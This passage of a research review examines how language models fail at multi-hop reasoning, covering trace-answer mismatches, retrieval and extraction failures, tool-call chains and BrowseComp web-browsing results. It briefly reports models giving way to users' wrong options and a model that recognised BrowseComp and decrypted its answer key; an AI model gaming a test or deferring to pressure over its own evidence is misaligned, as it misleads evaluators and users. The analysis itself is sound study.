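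The labels look fairly sound. GPT-4o checked 100 of the traces labelled as having correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, and in 86 it found the same option as the label. In 13 others it found no clear conclusion, so some of the contradictions may be traces that reach no clear answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also had a high share of contradictions (53% on the exam questions), but it gave way on only 17 of them.

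The figure of one half applies to errors caused by user pressure on mostly single-step questions, so it does not measure what share of ordinary multi-hop errors are contradictions. GSM8K, where most problems take several steps, had the lowest share at 32%, but that is only eight of 25 cases.

### Where the answer departs from the trace

Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible choice. Li and colleagues used these probabilities to look for the point at which the answer goes wrong. They gave Qwen3-32B its own reasoning trace, added a short opening for the answer, and read the probability of each option just before the answer letter.

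In 80 cases where the reasoning trace was right but the final answer was wrong, the correct option's letter was the most likely one 84% of the time, and its average probability was 0.82. In 197 cases where the trace was wrong but the answer was right, the correct letter was the most likely one only 1.5% of the time. In both groups, the probabilities usually matched the trace rather than the answer the model had given.

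Li and colleagues suggest that a wrong option named by the user overrides the right letter as the model writes its response, but they did not test this directly. The result is also puzzling, because a model picks its answer using these same probabilities and should usually output a letter with a probability of 0.82.

Chance may explain some of the cases. A model that usually picks letters at random in proportion to their probabilities will sometimes pick an unlikely one, and the researchers selected cases where the answer was wrong. The model may also write an explanation between the trace and the letter and reach a different option there, which a probe that goes straight to the letter would not detect. When the researchers used an opening the model had written itself, the right letter was still the most likely in 86% of cases. This is evidence against the second possibility if the opening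 included the whole explanation.

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, show that an explanation written after the reasoning trace can change the answer. They edited the ends of traces so that the traces reached a different option, then had six open reasoning models answer either immediately or after their usual explanation. On a question about Tunisia where the edited trace ended with 39%, QwQ-32B answered 39% when it had to answer immediately, but 24% when it could explain first.

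On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the researchers compared two kinds of edit to the reasoning trace. When the new conclusion came with a plausible argument, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed it 43% of the time when it wrote an explanation first and 63% of the time when it answered immediately. When the new conclusion came with no argument, the figures were 17% and 40%. The researchers planted these conclusions, so the figures are not natural error rates, and a model that ignores an unsupported conclusion may be right to do so. But the figures show that the explanation does more than summarize the trace.

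### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for giving the right answer in the right format, whether or not the trace supports that answer. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces and answers stop agreeing during training. They trained four small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on questions about images. They collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training, and had GPT-5 compare each trace's conclusion with the final answer.

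Mismatches between the final answer and the conclusion of the trace persisted throughout training and often became more common. When the two differed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion, as we would expect if the reward improved the answers but not the traces.

But the count also includes traces with no conclusion. The smallest model had a mismatch rate of 100% on one set of visual puzzles, more likely because its traces had stopped reaching conclusions than because it contradicted itself every time. On the same puzzles, 12.9% of the strongest model's responses had a mismatch and a right answer, and 3.6% had a mismatch and a wrong answer. Responses with a right trace and a wrong answer can be only part of that 3.6%.

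Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect in text models. After further reinforcement learning, one model followed the edited conclusions less often. The rate fell from 41% to 30% on GPQA and from 82% to 50% on factual questions. On ordinary questions, however, Arcuschin and colleagues and Ovalle and colleagues both found fewer mismatches between reasoning and answer when models used trained reasoning. Rewarding only the answer may make it depend less on the reasoning, but it has not made reasoning models more prone to these mismatches than ordinary models.

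### Making the answer match the trace

Li and colleagues tried to fix these mismatches in the pushback experiment by having Qwen3-32B rewrite its answer to match the option the trace had reached whenever the two disagreed. Overall accuracy fell by about two points on each set of questions. On the general-knowledge questions, the rewriting corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong. On the exam questions, it corrected 19% and changed 35% from right to wrong.

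Their explanation is that a trace written under pressure contains both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the rewritten answer is often the wrong one. There may also be a simpler reason. Rewriting can spoil an answer only if it was already right, so many of the mismatches probably had a wrong trace and a right answer. A program without access to the gold answer can't distinguish these from the cases it is meant to fix.

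Jo and colleagues had more success with a gentler method intended for scoring. They showed the model the question and its whole output, added "Answer:", and let it answer again without further reasoning. On MMLU, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1% with the best extraction rule to 87.1%. When the two methods disagreed, human readers sided with the new answer far more often. The method is useful when most apparent contradictions are extraction errors, but it would also hide real contradictions, because the model gets another chance to read the conclusion from its trace.

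Cao and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a reward, scored by a small separate model, for answers that the trace supports. This lowered the mismatch rate in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, and the three exceptions were all in the two smallest models. For the strongest model, mismatches on the visual puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose by half a percentage point. The reward also applies when the trace supports a wrong answer, and the share of such responses rose from 21.0% to 22.7%.

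## Letting the model look facts up

Deployed assistants can search, open pages and call other programs, known as tools, between steps, so they seldom have to rely on memory alone or on documents someone else chose. Press and colleagues' self-ask method ran one search per sub-question, and current agents may run dozens.

### Why the second search has to wait

*PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "When did Lothair II's mother die?" The model must first search for who she was, because it needs her name to write the second search, for her date of death. Searching for the whole question at once may not help, because the page that gives the date may never mention Lothair II.

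The search can easily go wrong at this point, because looking for Lothair II also brings up his father, Lothair I, whose name is so similar. The model then has two candidates for the mother, Ermengarde of Tours, who is the right one, and Ermengarde of Hesbaye, who was the mother of Lothair I. If it picks the second, it will search for her date of death, and a good search engine will return that date correctly, with nothing in the result to show that she is the wrong woman.

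Rajesh and colleagues' system reduces this risk by following several candidates at once. It scores how well each retrieved fact matches its sub-question, then takes the geometric mean along each chain. The chain through Ermengarde of Tours scored 0.92 and 0.94, for a mean of 0.93. The other chain ended with where the woman died (Angers) instead of when, but still scored 0.78 and 0.93, for a mean of 0.85. Almost all of the difference came from the first hop. Following up to five chains was only modestly better than following one, so the extra candidates seem to help with few questions.

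### Facts that the search never finds

Mo and colleagues measured how often a search system has the fact it needs at each hop. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer 2,417 MuSiQue questions in the self-ask style, with a keyword search returning three passages for each sub-question. For each of 6,404 hops, a judge model then labeled whether the passages collected so far contained the needed fact. Its labels matched those of human readers on 92% of a sample of 200.

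The last column of the table assumes that each search succeeds 68.5% of the time when all the earlier ones have succeeded. Mo and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Hop | Hops measured | Needed fact present | Expected from the first hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,417 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2,417 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 405 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

The two columns are close, so later searches may not be much harder than the first and may fail mostly because an earlier search failed. This evidence is only suggestive, since third and fourth hops occur only in the longer questions, which may be harder in other ways.

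Mo and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. In a retrieval failure, the search never returns the passage that MuSiQue lists as the source of the fact. In an extraction failure, the search returns that passage, but the judge cannot find the fact in it. By their main count, 30.7% of hops were retrieval failures and 27.3% were extraction failures. They conclude that nearly half of the failures would remain even with a perfect search engine.

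That conclusion depends on a loose definition of having the right passage. A stricter count, which checks retrieval hop by hop, gives only 598 extraction failures, about 9% of all hops and 18% of those where the fact was missing. The looser count adds roughly 1,160 hops that supposedly had the right passage, but only about 13 of them (1%) contained the fact, compared with 82% of the hops that had the right passage under the stricter count. Most of the added hops probably had a passage that belonged to another hop. The stricter count is therefore more believable, and by that count, retrieval failures account for about four fifths of the missing facts.

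The term "extraction failure" is also misleading, because the passages usually didn't contain the missing fact. A passage may say that Trey Parker created *South Park* without saying where he was born. Mo and colleagues searched the whole collection for the missing facts and found no passage stating them in 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases. These cases are mostly faults in the test's documents or mistakes by the judge, which was more likely to miss a fact that was present than to report one that was absent. Rajesh and colleagues found a similar problem when they reviewed 919 MuSiQue questions and classed 153 (17%) as unanswerable from the documents because of missing evidence, annotation errors or ambiguity.

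This design is a weaker test of whether the model can read what it finds. Mo and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag hops where the needed fact was missing. The system answered 68.7% of questions correctly when the classifier flagged no hops, and 8.5% when it flagged four. The classifier was right about only 79% of hops, so some questions with no flagged hops still lacked a fact. In other unflagged questions, GPT-4.1 mini probably had everything it needed and still answered wrongly.

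Better searching fixed some of the retrieval failures. When the system fetched 20 passages at each hop and a second model picked the best three, overall accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. The extra searching did not reduce the extraction failures, as expected if the facts were not in the collection.

### Searching in steps, or having everything at once

Astaraki and colleagues used their chemistry questions to compare search with giving models the right documents. In addition to the two conditions described earlier (no documents, and exactly the needed paragraphs), they had each model search for its own evidence. The model read the ten best passages from a first search and wrote a partial answer. It then either wrote a new query or finished, with a limit of five searches.

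The eleven models averaged 37.2% accuracy with no documents, 69.1% when given all the needed paragraphs, and 80.9% with step-by-step search. Every model did better when it searched than when it had the paragraphs from the start. This is surprising because a search can miss some of the needed evidence.

Most of search's advantage over being given the paragraphs seems to come from writing out steps. Searching forces a model to write partial answers, while some models given the paragraphs replied with just a name or a number. GPT-4o scored 25.6 points higher with search than with the paragraphs alone, but only 3.9 points higher when the prompt with the paragraphs also told it to reason step by step. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same instruction reduced search's lead from 16.4 points to 3.0 with reasoning off, and from 12.8 to 2.9 with reasoning on.

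Astaraki and colleagues attribute the rest to focus. At each step, the model works on one gap in its knowledge, sees mainly the passages for that gap and can abandon a bad start. Extra writing alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Claude with reasoning off wrote less when it searched (an average of 715 tokens, against 910) and still did better. But the searches also returned passages outside the supplied paragraphs, and some may have stated a fact more clearly. Giving models the needed paragraphs one at a time would help separate the two explanations.

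Searching also introduced new errors. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only when it searched, but searching also made it miss about 11% that it had answered correctly from the paragraphs, so its overall accuracy was just 2.7 points higher than with the paragraphs.

### Wrong answers with the evidence in hand

Averaged over the models, 87.3% of the wrong answers in the step-by-step runs were what Astaraki and colleagues call composition failures. In these, the model retrieved text containing the right answer at some step but named something else, answered too vaguely or merged several candidates. An error can count as a composition failure even if the model didn't find the earlier hops.

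When Astaraki and colleagues also required the search to have found every hop, the figure was 58.6%. They describe it as a share of "all errors", meaning all the wrong answers in the step-by-step runs, not just those where the search found every hop. The numbers support that reading, because a search that has found every hop has nearly always found the answer too, so a rate among those cases alone should be above 87.3%. The models missed about 19% of the questions when they searched, so roughly 11% of all questions ended in a composition failure with every hop found.

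Some of these may not be reasoning failures. A hop counted as found if any retrieved text mentioned its key entity or relation, and a passage can mention Trey Parker without giving his birthplace. A question with a wrong gold answer could also end up in this category.

On questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy still fell from 77.9% when the search found something on every hop to 49.2% when it missed at least one. Accuracy was also lower in runs that stopped too early (61.5%) than in runs that stopped at a sensible point (74.2%). It was lowest in runs where the model kept pursuing a similar but wrong chemical.

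### Chains of tool calls

A company's AI assistant may need to look up a customer in one database and use the customer number to find an order in another. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks like this, using more than 8,000 small programs that fetch data from real databases in 62 subject areas. The scorer reruns each model's calls to these programs and checks what they return, so a model can use any sequence of calls that works.

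The table compares tasks that need one call with chains in which each call depends on the result of the previous one. The last column shows the score the product rule predicts for two calls, which is the square of the one-call score.

| Model | One call | Chain of calls | Product rule for two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.3% | 36.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5% | 38.1% | 24.5% |
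| GLM-5.1 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 22.6% |

These four models all did at least as well on chains as the rule predicts. The weakest model in the study did worse, falling from 49.2% on single calls to 13.2% on chains. The comparison is rough because single calls and chains used different questions, but it suggests that the stronger models' trouble with short chains comes largely from mistakes they also make on single calls.

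As the chains got longer, every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its accuracy. This result is based on few long chains. The 869 chains had two to five calls each but averaged only 2.04, so at most about 40 had more than two.

Choosing the right tool was a fairly small part of the difficulty. On the one-call tasks, GPT-5.5 chose the right tool 92.8% of the time. It also supplied the right values in 81.8% of cases and gave a correct, supported answer in 70.4%. In about 11% of cases, then, it made a correct call but still answered badly, more often because it added unsupported information than because it misread or cut short the result.

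In a chain of calls, the value passed from one call to the next serves as the bridge entity. GPT-5.5 got this value right in 60% of 790 cases, the best result of any model. When the value had to be taken from a document and used in a database call, the model succeeded in only 16 of 58 cases. Some of the failures are due to flaws in the test, since human reviewers rated only 87% of a sample of 60 chained questions as high quality.

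### Browsing the web

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In the comparison published with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 87.4%. Using several agents in parallel can raise scores. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several.

Differences of a point or two between models mean little, because the set-ups vary. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question. The same site gives two scores for the open model Qwen3.5, 78.6% and 69.0%, from runs that differed only in how the system cleared old material from the prompt. Answers have also leaked onto the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized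 the test and decrypted its answer key.

The detailed error analyses cover earlier models. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) sorts the 335 wrong answers from a run in which GPT-5 answered 73.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Gold answer appeared in the search record |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer naming something else | 50.4% | 64% |
| No definite answer | 31.6% | 56% |
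| Near miss, such as a different spelling or a year slightly off | 9.0% | 80% |
| Refusal before searching | 9.0% | 13% |
| All failures | 100% | 58% |

GPT-5 had therefore come across the right answer in most of its failures, but it may not have had the evidence to recognize it. The check looked for distinctive names in the record, and a name can appear on a page without any sign that it fits the question. Some of the near misses may also be correct answers spelled differently.

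*Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces most BrowseComp failures to an earlier stage. It labels each failure by the first stage at which the agent could no longer recover, and about 78% of those on BrowseComp began with a wrong search direction. Such failures were much less common on FRAMES, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles. They made up only about 6% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where agents more often went wrong when combining evidence. The BrowseComp result is compatible with the one for GPT-5, because an agent pursuing the wrong candidate can still come across the right one.

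*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) describes how that happens by comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, using an imaginary search for a cozy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside. Both models might start by checking a famous chain such as Ichiran. If the clues don't fit, GPT-5.5 tends to drop Ichiran and return to the original description, while Claude Opus 4.7 often keeps searching for more about Ichiran. This is the Ermengarde mistake, except that the model has more chances to correct it. The comparison comes from cases where GPT-5.5 did better, so it does not show how often either model gets stuck.

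The two models were tested on BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), people have marked which documents are relevant to each of the benchmark's 830 questions and which are enough to answer it. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent found the evidence before asking whether it used that evidence properly, which they can't do reliably on the open web.

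Models can find the evidence and still answer wrongly. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean browsing test, agents made many of their errors after finding relevant pages, when they lost track of their candidates or of the conditions those candidates had to meet. Faulty tool use seems to matter less. In one set of 100 BrowseComp tasks from *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), 75% of the steps were free of technical errors, such as calling the wrong tool or failing to open a page, but only 17% of the answers were right. On GAIA, 28% of the steps were free of such errors, yet 63% of the answers were right. In the same study, GPT-5 mini mostly failed by stopping early or skimming pages, while a smaller open model kept going but wrote poor queries and overlooked what it had found.

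### What search leaves to the model

Search lets a model find and read facts instead of recalling them. A model that never learned or cannot recall when Ermengarde of Tours died can still answer if it finds the right page. But it has to plan the hops, choose the right Ermengarde and carry her name into the next query. A mistake in any of these steps is a reasoning failure, even if it appears in the record as a page the search never found.

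Models still rely on memory when they can search. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes thought of candidates from memory, so a model with better recall may search better. Memory can also lead a model to stop searching too early. Astaraki and colleagues looked at multi-hop questions that GPT-5 could answer without documents. In 32% of them, it stopped after the one compulsory search without having found evidence for every hop, although it was told to verify the answer.

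Looking things up can replace a right answer with a wrong one. When allowed to search, the models in that study missed an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Some of these errors may be due to ordinary variation between attempts, which the researchers could have estimated by asking the same questions twice without search.
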